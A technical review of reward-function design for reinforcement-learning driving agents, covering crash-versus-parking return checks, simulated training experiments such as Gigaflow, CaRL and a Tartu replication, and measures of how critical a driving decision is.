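### A crash halfway compared with a parked car

People often find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to score either one. If nearly everyone prefers one drive but the reward function gives the other a higher return, the reward function is wrong. Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car.

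They could calculate returns for only nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision appeared impossible in the remaining task. They added up the rewards without discounting and assumed good driving up to the crash.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
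| City routes, CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Overtaking on a highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City routes, reward based on speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City routes, with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City routes, with a preset target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The journal prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but that value doesn't match the journal's formula or later results, so the table gives the value that matches both.

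Only the first two rewards score the parked car higher than the crash. In the other seven, the reward for progress before the crash far outweighs the penalty. The roundabout reward subtracts 10 points for a collision, but the car gains that many in about 0.2 seconds of driving at 5 m/s. CARLA's original reward, as Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, the same amount it adds for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

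Discounting would generally make this worse, because the penalty comes after the progress.

In all nine cases, however, a successful drive has the highest return of the three, so an agent that can drive the whole route safely has no incentive to crash. The wrong order matters when the agent cannot drive safely, for example because it is still poorly trained or the road is icy, since the reward then favours setting off anyway.

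The same method can expose subtler problems. Suppose a reward equals the share of the route completed. One taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both receive an average reward of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second.

### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can rank the parked car above a certain crash and still favour driving at a very high risk of crashing. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the indifference point, the success rate at which driving and parking have the same expected return. If p is the probability of a successful drive, then

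G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

For each crash there are p/(1 − p) successful drives. Each covers the full route, and the crashed drive covers half of it, so

km per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km route and subtracts 10 for a collision. A successful drive scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, satisfies 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 5/15, or one third, which means one success for every two crashes. Those three drives cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km, so the break-even rate is one crash per 10 km.

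In this set-up, the break-even distance per crash equals the penalty, however long the route is. With a penalty C and a route of L kilometres, the break-even point is (C − L/2)/L successes per crash. Adding the half route driven before the crash gives C/L routes, or C kilometres. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km between crashes therefore needs a penalty of 500,000 points if each kilometre of progress earns one point.

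That is a realistic order of magnitude. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in harder settings such as San Francisco.

The published rewards fell far short of this. The strictest, from LeTS-Drive, breaks even at p = 0.9617, or about 25 successful drives per crash. Because its routes are only about 40 metres long, that is one crash per 1.02 km. The intersection reward breaks even at one crash per 0.11 km. Under the other seven, a car that is certain to crash halfway still scores higher than one that stays parked.

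For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old crashes by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, driving would score higher than parking for a policy that crashes almost 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

The comparison is rough. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may also record light contact, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game, where road standards don't apply. LeTS-Drive's penalty also grows with the square of the speed, and the calculation assumes a crash at walking pace, about 5 km/h. At 50 km/h, with everything else unchanged, the break-even point would rise to about 87 km per crash, still far below the roughly 2,000 km implied for the drunk teenager.

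The indifference point is the crash rate above which parking would have a higher return than driving. It also doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because the best available policy may crash much less often than that.

Choosing the required rate is a separate problem. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the penalty for a crash that kills one person should equal the reward for 11.6 million kilometres of progress.

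### The car that never moves

The main objection to such large penalties is that an agent that crashes constantly early in training would learn to stay parked. It would then gather no more driving experience and never improve. The same objection was raised earlier against heavy weights in a sum.

In the worked example, driving scores higher than parking only if the crash penalty is smaller than the average number of kilometres between crashes. With a penalty of 500,000, a beginner policy that crashes every 5 km would lose an average of about 100,000 points per kilometre. With a penalty of 4, it would gain 0.2 points per kilometre, so driving would still score higher than parking.

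Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives well, or that the designer can begin with a low penalty and raise it as the policy improves. In the example, the penalty could rise from 4 to 900 once the car manages 1,000 km per crash. The low penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, because the penalty reaches its true value by the end of training and the true reward determines which policy is best. They also argue against keeping the penalty low permanently, because a penalty that suits an unskilled policy becomes too small as the policy improves.

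This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave testing it to future work. A practical difficulty is that, as the car improves, crashes become so rare that the agent needs an enormous amount of driving to learn from them. Simulation can supply some of this driving. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, cite more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow, which trains a policy in traffic driven by copies of itself.

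### Loopholes, gaps and tuning by trial and error

A loophole is a way to earn reward that defeats the designer's purpose. The standard example is a car that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. To test a suspicious behaviour, the designer calculates the return of the observed drive and of a version changed just enough to remove the behaviour. If the observed drive scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a fault in the learning algorithm.

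Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the researchers had already removed them through tuning. More recently, Sisask and colleagues found that their trained cars sometimes drove in the oncoming lane to pass cars waiting at a red light.

An outcome missing from the reward effectively has a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues list eight outcomes relevant to driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the outside world. They judged that all ten rewards lacked at least one of these, though they admit this judgement is subjective.

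The opposite problem is counting an outcome twice. If a reward includes both a collision penalty and a charge for repairs, damage to the car appears in both. It is better to take the car's repair costs out of the collision penalty than to remove either term, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair charge also covers ordinary wear.

The trial-and-error check concerns how the designer chose the weights. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by hand. They trained an agent, looked at how it drove, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

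*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, describes experts searching by hand for a dense reward that speeds up learning and still improves performance on the real task.

Tuning a reward function risks fitting it to one algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. Weights that work well for an agent trained for a day may work badly for one trained for a month, which has more time to exploit their flaws. Tuning also biases comparisons between algorithms, because it favours the one used during tuning.

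Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward, and may correct the true reward after a trained agent's behaviour reveals something about what people want. Trial and error remains common in reward design, which Xu and Alrifaee described in 2026 as often heuristic.

The last check is whether a paper fully describes the problem the agent has to solve. Only one of the ten papers gave the complete reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without these, outsiders cannot calculate the returns. Knox and colleagues also suspect that papers with such gaps tend to have other design problems.

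### The checks applied to a reward from 2026

The reward function that Li and colleagues published in 2026 is a weighted sum simple enough to check by hand. Its most important terms here are the 1 point per metre and the 40-point collision penalty. It also includes a bonus for finishing the route.

The trained agent reached a return of nearly 200, so a 200-metre route is a reasonable test. Without the speed bonus, a centred car that crashes halfway earns 100 − 40 = 60 points, and a parked car earns 0. The reward function therefore wrongly ranks crashing halfway above staying parked, as it would on any route longer than 80 metres. Including the speed bonus would widen the gap, and the finishing bonus makes no difference because neither car finishes.

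A shorter route has an indifference point. Over 40 metres, success earns 40 points and a crash halfway earns 20 − 40 = −20, so the expected reward is zero when the probability of success, p, is 20/60, or one third. The break-even distance is then (0.5 + 0.5) × 40 = 40 metres per crash, and a finishing bonus would lower it further. Because this reward gives one point per metre, matching the American average of 800,000 km per crash would take a penalty of 800 million points.

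The remaining checks need little or no arithmetic:

- The speed and lane terms are shaping rewards. The lane penalty continues for as long as the car is off-centre, so it is not potential-based and can discourage a necessary swerve.
- Distance counts only when the car goes in the correct direction. If reversing costs nothing, a car could drive forward ten metres, back up and earn the same ten points again. The published formula doesn't rule this out.
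- The reward has no terms for comfort, fuel or traffic rules, and it pays for forward movement twice, through distance and through speed.
- Li and colleagues state the discount factor and most of the weights but not the size of the finishing bonus, and they give no reasons for the values they chose.

Other recent rewards have similar proportions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision, so on these two terms alone, one arrival offsets two collisions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so three arrivals offset five such collisions. Both rewards also have terms that apply at every step, which would shift these ratios.

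*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) avoids part of the problem. It evaluates driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If a stretch includes a collision, its return is −5 regardless of the car's progress, and the agent loses the value of everything that would have followed. Progress during a stretch can therefore never make up for a crash in it, although the car keeps the reward from earlier stretches.

The same arithmetic works for the scores researchers use to compare finished policies. Xu and Alrifaee's score adds 1 when a car gets through an intersection and subtracts 1 for a collision. If we ignore the score's comfort penalty, 100 successful crossings and 50 collisions score the same as 50 successful crossings and no collisions.

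### What an imperfect learner will do

These calculations rank drives by their returns but cannot predict which drives an agent will learn to produce. What an agent learns can differ greatly from what the ranking suggests, as it did for Cornelisse and colleagues' agents. Each agent received 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The drive continued after a collision, so an agent that hit another car once and then reached its goal earned 0.25, more than the 0 it would have earned by staying put.

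When checked by calculation, this reward fails in much the same way as the seven in the survey. Yet after training, an average of only 0.44% of the agents in each test scene collided, and 99.81% reached their goals. Agents earned 1 point for arriving without a collision, four times as much as for arriving with one, and in most scenes they could evidently learn to avoid collisions on the way.

That does not make them as safe as human drivers. A scene lasts nine seconds. If an agent covers 100 metres in that time, a collision rate of 0.44% per scene amounts to about one collision per 23 km, although this counts any contact between vehicles as a collision. The calculation correctly shows that the reward penalises crashing only lightly, but finding out how often these agents would crash requires training them.

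A reward function may also pass every check and still produce a dangerous policy, because the agent trained too briefly, rarely encountered the situation that matters or settled on a poor strategy. To tell a learning failure from a reward failure, a researcher can compare the return of a crashed drive with that of a careful drive through the same scene. If the careful drive has the higher return, the agent failed to learn what the reward encouraged, and if the crashed drive does, the reward is at fault. Only three of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping reported returns.

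## Training experiments that compare reward functions

The cleanest way to compare two reward functions is to train the same agent twice, with the same amount of driving in the same simulator, and change only the reward. Most of the comparisons below also change something else, such as the network size, the amount of driving or the surrounding traffic.

### A dense and a simple reward in the same simulator

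Jaeger and colleagues came close to that ideal in CARLA. One of their rewards was the product of route progress and penalty factors described earlier. The other came from Roach, a popular CARLA planner that also uses PPO. Roach's reward adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate at every step.

The agents drove 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction. Jaeger and colleagues also varied the mini-batch size, the number of driving steps PPO averages over for each change to the network's weights.

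| Mini-batch | Roach's dense reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 steps | 34 ± 7 | 21 ± 11 |
| 1,024 steps | 2 ± 2 | 38 ± 3 |

Each entry is the mean driving score of five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

With small batches, the dense reward did better because it gives the agent feedback on every aspect of its driving. With large batches, the dense-reward agent got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. On many routes it hardly drove, since a stationary car still earns the rewards for position and heading. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

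Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise help an agent leave a local optimum. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent that was only starting to accelerate needed more weight updates. If the total amount of driving stayed the same, batches four times as large meant a quarter as many updates.

The best result for the simple reward, 38, is only four points above the best for the dense one. Given the spread between runs, five runs each are too few to rule out chance. The larger gain came from collecting experience from many simulators in parallel, which big batches make possible. Jaeger and colleagues trained the simple-reward agent on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on eight graphics processors. Its driving score was 64, compared with 31 for a similar agent trained on 10 million steps.

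That is 42 points more than Roach scored with its original settings, but Roach trained for only 10 million steps, so the gap reflects both the reward and thirty times as much training. PDM-Lite, a planner built from hand-written rules, still scored higher, at 73, but it has an unrealistic advantage because it gets information from CARLA about which hazard is coming.

### Why cars waited at green lights

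Under Roach's reward, some agents stopped at a red light and stayed there when it turned green. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises and the car stops receiving that reward. But CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that doesn't move soon receives the reward again.

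Suppose the speed term gives up to 1 point per second for matching the desired speed, and the light is green for 10 seconds and then red for 30. A car that never moves earns 30 points per cycle at no risk. A skilled driver who always matches the desired speed earns 40. A half-trained car that tries to drive might earn 0.9 points per second and crash after a minute, for a total of 54, which is less than the 60 points the stationary car earns in two cycles.

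In this example, continuing to drive skilfully has the highest return, so by the test at the end of the previous section, the agent failed to learn what the reward encouraged. The reward still made that failure likely, because a policy that makes no progress also earns a lot of reward. In many training runs, the agent eventually abandoned the habit. Even so, the final policies approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably so that the lights would turn red before the car arrived.

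The simple reward removes the incentive, because a stationary car earns nothing.

### Self-play with random reward weights

In CARLA, the simulator's own rules control the other cars, but in self-play, copies of the policy drive them, so the traffic improves as the agent does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used self-play on a very large scale in Gigaflow, a simulator built for the purpose. A single network with six million weights controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in one scene.

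The reward is a sum of terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and keeping to the centre and direction of the lane, with penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for abrupt movements. Each road user gets its own random weights for these terms and receives them as inputs, a method called reward conditioning. As a result, some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

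Drivers cannot see each other's reward weights, so a car approaching a junction has to learn to handle other cars that may or may not try to avoid a crash. After training, a developer can choose a driving style by setting the weights. For example, lowering the red-light weight made the policy more likely to run red lights.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, that comes to under $8,000. In a test where several motorway lanes merged into one, cars got through reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

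Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training, and it beat the previous best result on all three. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided five of them.

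The best-known figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from a different test inside Gigaflow. That is more than three times the American average distance per police-reported crash, but the two numbers measure different things. Human drivers share the road with strangers who drive differently from them, while every road user in the Gigaflow test was a copy of the same policy with its weights set to put safety first. The researchers had also reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements.

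The Waymax scenes are each shorter than 100 metres, so together they cover less than 4,410 kilometres. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one per 880 kilometres. Ordinary driving would probably produce a lower rate, because many of these scenes involve merges, unprotected turns and other close interactions, but 880 kilometres is still far short of 3 million.

### The attempt to build on Gigaflow in Tartu

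Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia, who published their results in August 2026, wanted to train a similar policy that they could eventually use on Tartu's streets. Their reward followed Gigaflow's, with random weights for most terms, and their training map contained 436 kilometres of the city's lanes. They trained one network with a Deep Sets design similar to Gigaflow's and another with a Transformer, the design behind most language models.

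| CARLA benchmark | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The comparison of these driving scores favours Gigaflow. The Tartu networks had about 600,000 weights, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. Each trained on a single graphics processor for eight to ten days, in which the Deep Sets network completed 630 years of simulated driving and the Transformer 57. Gigaflow also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had not been trained on any CARLA roads.

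Crashes explain little of the gap. Across the three benchmarks, the Transformer collided with 15 vehicles and one pedestrian, broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. It lost most of its points by running red lights and stop signs, leaving the route, or getting stuck.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the car's red-light violations. About 84% happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. In training, the car lost reward only if it touched the line while the light was red. The CARLA benchmark also counts a violation if the car has passed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. In those cases, the car was probably following the rule it had learned in training.

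The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The training simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car could swing into that lane, drive around the line and enter the junction without a penalty.

The reward only weakly discouraged driving on the wrong side. At the weights used for testing, a car driving directly against a lane's direction loses about 0.025 points per tenth of a second. A car that takes a two-second detour through the oncoming lane therefore loses 0.5 points, half the penalty for crossing the red line, and avoids waiting at the light. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would close this loophole. They cannot explain why Gigaflow ran so few red lights, since as far as they know it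 modelled the lights in much the same way.

The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers included no penalty for failing to stop at a stop sign. Of the 117 stop-sign violations they observed, 62% occurred when there was no other vehicle to yield to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

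The team staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line to test whether the policy used the stop lines. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers repeated the test with the stop lines hidden from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to coordinate with each other without learning who has priority. This works well among copies of the same policy, but human drivers on either road would expect the main-road car to keep going.

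At pedestrian crossings, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes when a pedestrian stood waiting at the kerb. When the pedestrian walked across, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of the scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. The reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians.

The random weights produced different driving styles. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum weight made no difference. About 19% of pairs would be expected to include at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. In these pairs, the other car's weight hardly mattered, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to avoid collisions with a reckless one.

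### Two rewards in unfamiliar traffic

A policy trained only with copies of itself may depend on how those copies drive. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested this for two rewards in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. The simple reward had terms for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The complex reward followed Gigaflow in adding terms for comfort, lane position, direction and speed, but used fixed weights. They trained the same network with each reward for 10¹¹ steps of self-play, a tenth of Gigaflow's total.

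The test used 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, with dense traffic, merges and blocked lanes. In one version, a self-play policy also drove the other vehicles. In the second, these vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that makes each car keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead.

The simple-reward policy caused almost no collisions among self-play drivers. Among formula-driven cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily during training. The complex-reward policy showed the same pattern with a larger gap. The formula-driven cars are predictable and cooperative, so more aggressive traffic does not explain the extra collisions.

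This is evidence against the idea that detailed guidance makes a policy more robust, but the complex reward had larger penalties as well as more terms. The base penalties for a collision and for leaving the road were each 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the larger penalties from that of the extra terms.

Distelzweig and colleagues regard Gigaflow's random weights as an effective remedy because they expose the policy to many kinds of driver. The method requires a huge amount of training, and the designer still has to choose the range of the weights. Surprisingly, a cautious version of their own policy with random weights collided slightly more often than the normal version, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic creates dangerous situations.

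### Barrier-function rewards against distance and time to collision

The barrier-function reward described earlier penalises actions that use up the safety margin too quickly. Xu and Alrifaee compared it with a reward based on distance and one based on time to collision. All three used the same progress reward and PPO settings. The score, as in the previous section, is successful crossings minus collisions, with a small deduction for discomfort.

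| Safety reward | Settings tried | Mean score | Standard deviation | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 9 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Distance | 24 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Time to collision | 20 | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |

The barrier function does much better on average, but the averages depend on which settings the researchers chose to try. Each alternative has two thresholds, and a bad value for either threshold can produce poor results in every combination that includes it. With the best settings, the barrier function gets only 0.8 more vehicles through the intersection than time to collision does in a 60-second test.

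The barrier function's main advantage is therefore that it is easier to tune. With only a few training runs, a designer is more likely to get a usable policy from it than from time to collision, though a thorough search of the settings may make time to collision almost as good. The evidence is also limited to small model vehicles with a top speed of 1 m/s, at a single intersection with no human drivers.

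### Half an hour of human driving

An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. A designer can add a reward term to discourage each habit, but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026) argue that this is laborious and brittle. They count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow. Their own reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They use recordings of human driving in place of the other terms.

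Training has two stages. First, a network learns by imitation from a small sample of human driving in Waymo's recordings. It isn't a good driver, but it gives each action a probability that reflects what people tend to do. The researchers then freeze this network and train a new policy by self-play, minimising

loss = PPO loss + λ × KL(human model ‖ policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two networks give every action the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the policy to resemble the human model.

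Suppose the human model brakes at a crossing with probability 0.9 and holds speed with probability 0.1. If the policy brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If it brakes only 10% of the time, the divergence is about 1.76. The policy can depart from human habits only where the reward makes up for the added loss.

The test placed each policy among replayed human traffic in 10,000 scenes that it had not seen in training.

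| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

The last column counts every collision, including those the car did not cause. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data helped little. A leading imitation learner trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%. But the human data also roughly doubled the share of drives in which the car left the road, so the overall success rate hardly changed.

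The remaining collisions were much milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% with it. The number of these severe collisions fell from about 50 to one.

A likely reason is that the policy stopped rushing. Discounting gives an agent an incentive to reach its goal as early as possible, while people do not usually drive that way. The policies with human data took 64 steps to finish on average, compared with 38 for those without it. They also kept longer gaps and yielded more often at junctions.

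Replayed vehicles do not react to the car, so one may cut in and make a crash unavoidable. Cornelisse and colleagues excluded collisions they did not consider the car's fault, but that requires a rule for assigning fault. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. It remains unclear how well any of these results carry over to real traffic.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that rewards human-like driving. It rewards each action with the logarithm of the probability that a large model of human driving gives it, so an action with a probability of 0.5 receives about −0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 receives −4.6. The method also adds a divergence term. It scored 0.741 on Waymo's test of how realistic simulated traffic is, compared with 0.710 for self-play without this guidance.

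Both methods guide the agent at every step without hand-written rules about how to drive. The guidance comes from recordings of drivers, so it includes whatever those drivers did, and the designer still has to choose how much weight to give it.

### Simple rewards or detailed guidance

Researchers disagree about how closely a reward should prescribe the way an agent drives. Jaeger and colleagues want the reward to specify the outcome and leave the method open. They argue that detailed terms make the policy only as good as the rules behind them and create traps such as the green light. Supporters of detailed guidance reply that outcomes are too rare to learn from efficiently, and that outcomes never capture many of the things people expect of a driver.

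Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "simple" differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues cite the same reward as an example of heavy engineering. Jaeger and colleagues' reward includes factors for lane position, speed and comfort, so it is simple mainly in how it combines them. The reward with only goal, collision and off-road terms is much sparser.

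The table lists scores for four learned policies with different rewards on the same nuPlan benchmark, with reactive traffic. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained one of them, *TerraZero*, at the company Applied Intuition. They used a reward with many randomly weighted terms, as in Gigaflow, and added scripted road users such as jaywalkers, parked cars and crashed vehicles. The table also includes PDM-Closed, a planner that uses hand-written rules instead of learning.

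| Planner | Reward in training | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy | Goal, collision, leaving the road | 67.2 | 91.5 | 39.2 |
| CaRL, by Jaeger and colleagues | Route completion times penalty factors | 90.6 | 97.1 | 88.6 |
| PDM-Closed | None | 92.1 | 97.9 | 94.7 |
| Gigaflow | Many terms, random weights | 93.8 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
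| TerraZero | Many terms, random weights | 94.2 | 99.0 | 97.9 |

The policy trained with the sparsest reward scores lowest, and those trained with the most detailed rewards score highest. The gap is widest in comfort, which the sparsest reward does not cover. These results favour detailed rewards, but the policies also differ in network, traffic and amount of training. Gigaflow trained on about a trillion steps, counting each road user separately, and CaRL on 500 million. Jaeger and colleagues' best nuPlan model, trained on a billion steps, reached 93.1, only 0.7 points behind Gigaflow.

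The benchmark may be too easy to show which reward function is better. Distelzweig and colleagues note that PDM-Closed scores above 92 on it by following its lane and checking for collisions. On InterPlan, a harder set of scenes with roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers, PDM-Closed and the policy with the sparsest reward both scored 42. TerraZero scored 71, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the scripted hazards in its training. Those hazards resemble the ones in the test, so TerraZero's higher score is weak evidence about its reward.

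Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. Gigaflow scored 92 on Longest6, while CaRL scored 64 on Longest6 v2, where traffic drives two to three times as fast. The scoring rules can also conflict. CARLA's score penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan's has no penalty for running red lights.

Separating outcomes from habits, as in the previous section, resolves much of the disagreement. Stopping at a stop sign when the junction is empty has no effect on collisions or arrival, so a driving policy won't learn to do it, however long it trains, unless the reward or the training data includes it. A penalty for ignoring the sign encodes something people want, and Jaeger and colleagues' reward also has one.

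The main disagreement is over reward terms for driving habits, such as matching a calculated speed. The most direct evidence is Jaeger and colleagues' experiment with the two batch sizes, which supports a dense reward for small-scale training and a simple one for large-scale training. The experiment tested only one algorithm and one dense reward. Jaeger and colleagues warn that their simple reward may be harder to learn from with Q-learning methods, which learn from one step to the next, than with PPO.

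### From simulation to public roads

All of these experiments, including those at Applied Intuition, were run in simulation, so they do not show how well such policies drive on public roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that techniques for transferring a policy to a real vehicle must come before any claim about the physical world, and Jaeger and colleagues leave this transfer to future work.

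Like many agents in this field, the policies receive positions instead of camera images. The Tartu policies trained with perfect information, whereas Gigaflow adds some noise and hides some objects, and the nuPlan and Waymax recordings contain real detection errors.

Sisask and colleagues plan to put their policy in a real car, but they think it still collides and leaves the road too often and follows traffic rules too inconsistently. They want to train larger networks for longer and add either more reward terms or human data. For some rules, human data may be the only practical choice, because they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded at a stop line. They also intend to add hidden objects and detection errors to training.

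## What makes a driving decision critical

Training experiments show how often a policy crashes, but not which of the hundreds of decisions in a drive led to a crash. Finding that decision requires a definition of "critical". Some definitions are based on how close the car is to a crash, and others on how much its choice affects the outcome. These can give opposite results just before an impact, when the car is very close to a crash but its choice may no longer affect the outcome.

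### A worked example

A car is driving at 10 m/s toward a pedestrian standing in its lane, with parked cars on both sides. Its brakes can slow it at 6 m/s², so it needs v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to stop. Every 0.1 seconds it chooses either to brake or to hold its speed, so at 10 m/s it covers one metre between decisions.

The reward is 10 for completing the drive and −100 for a collision at any speed, without discounting. Touching the brakes earlier than necessary reduces the reward by 0.2 to account for lost time. After the decision in question, the car follows a policy of holding its speed for as long as it can still stop, then braking.

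| Distance | Q(brake) | Q(hold speed) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 9.8 | 10 | The car has plenty of time to brake later |
| 9 m | 10 | −100 | Holding speed leaves 8 m, too little to stop |
| 7 m | −100 | −100 | The car hits the pedestrian either way |

The next table applies the main definitions to these three moments.

| Measure | 40 m | 9 m | 7 m | Most critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
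| Time to collision | 4.0 s | 0.9 s | 0.7 s | 7 m |
| Braking required, as a share of braking available | 21% | 93% | 119% | 7 m |
| Best action value minus the average | 0.1 | 55 | 0 | 9 m |
| Size of the advantage, if the car holds speed | 0 | 110 | 0 | 9 m |
| Size of the advantage, if the car brakes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 40 m |
| Average loss from one random action | 0.1 | 55 | 0 | 9 m |
| Time left to start braking | 3.2 s | 0.07 s | None | 9 m |

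### Physical danger

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. The brake threat number compares the braking a car needs with the braking it has. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, it is

brake threat number = (v² / 2d) / a_max

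At 7 metres the car would have to decelerate at 7.1 m/s² but can manage only 6, a ratio of 1.19. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of such measures, explains that braking alone cannot prevent the crash when this ratio is 1 or above.

Unlike time to collision, the brake threat number accounts for the road surface. If rain halves the available braking to 3 m/s², a car 16 metres from an obstacle has the same 1.6 seconds to collision as on a dry road. But its brake threat number rises from 0.52 to 1.04, so it can no longer stop in time.

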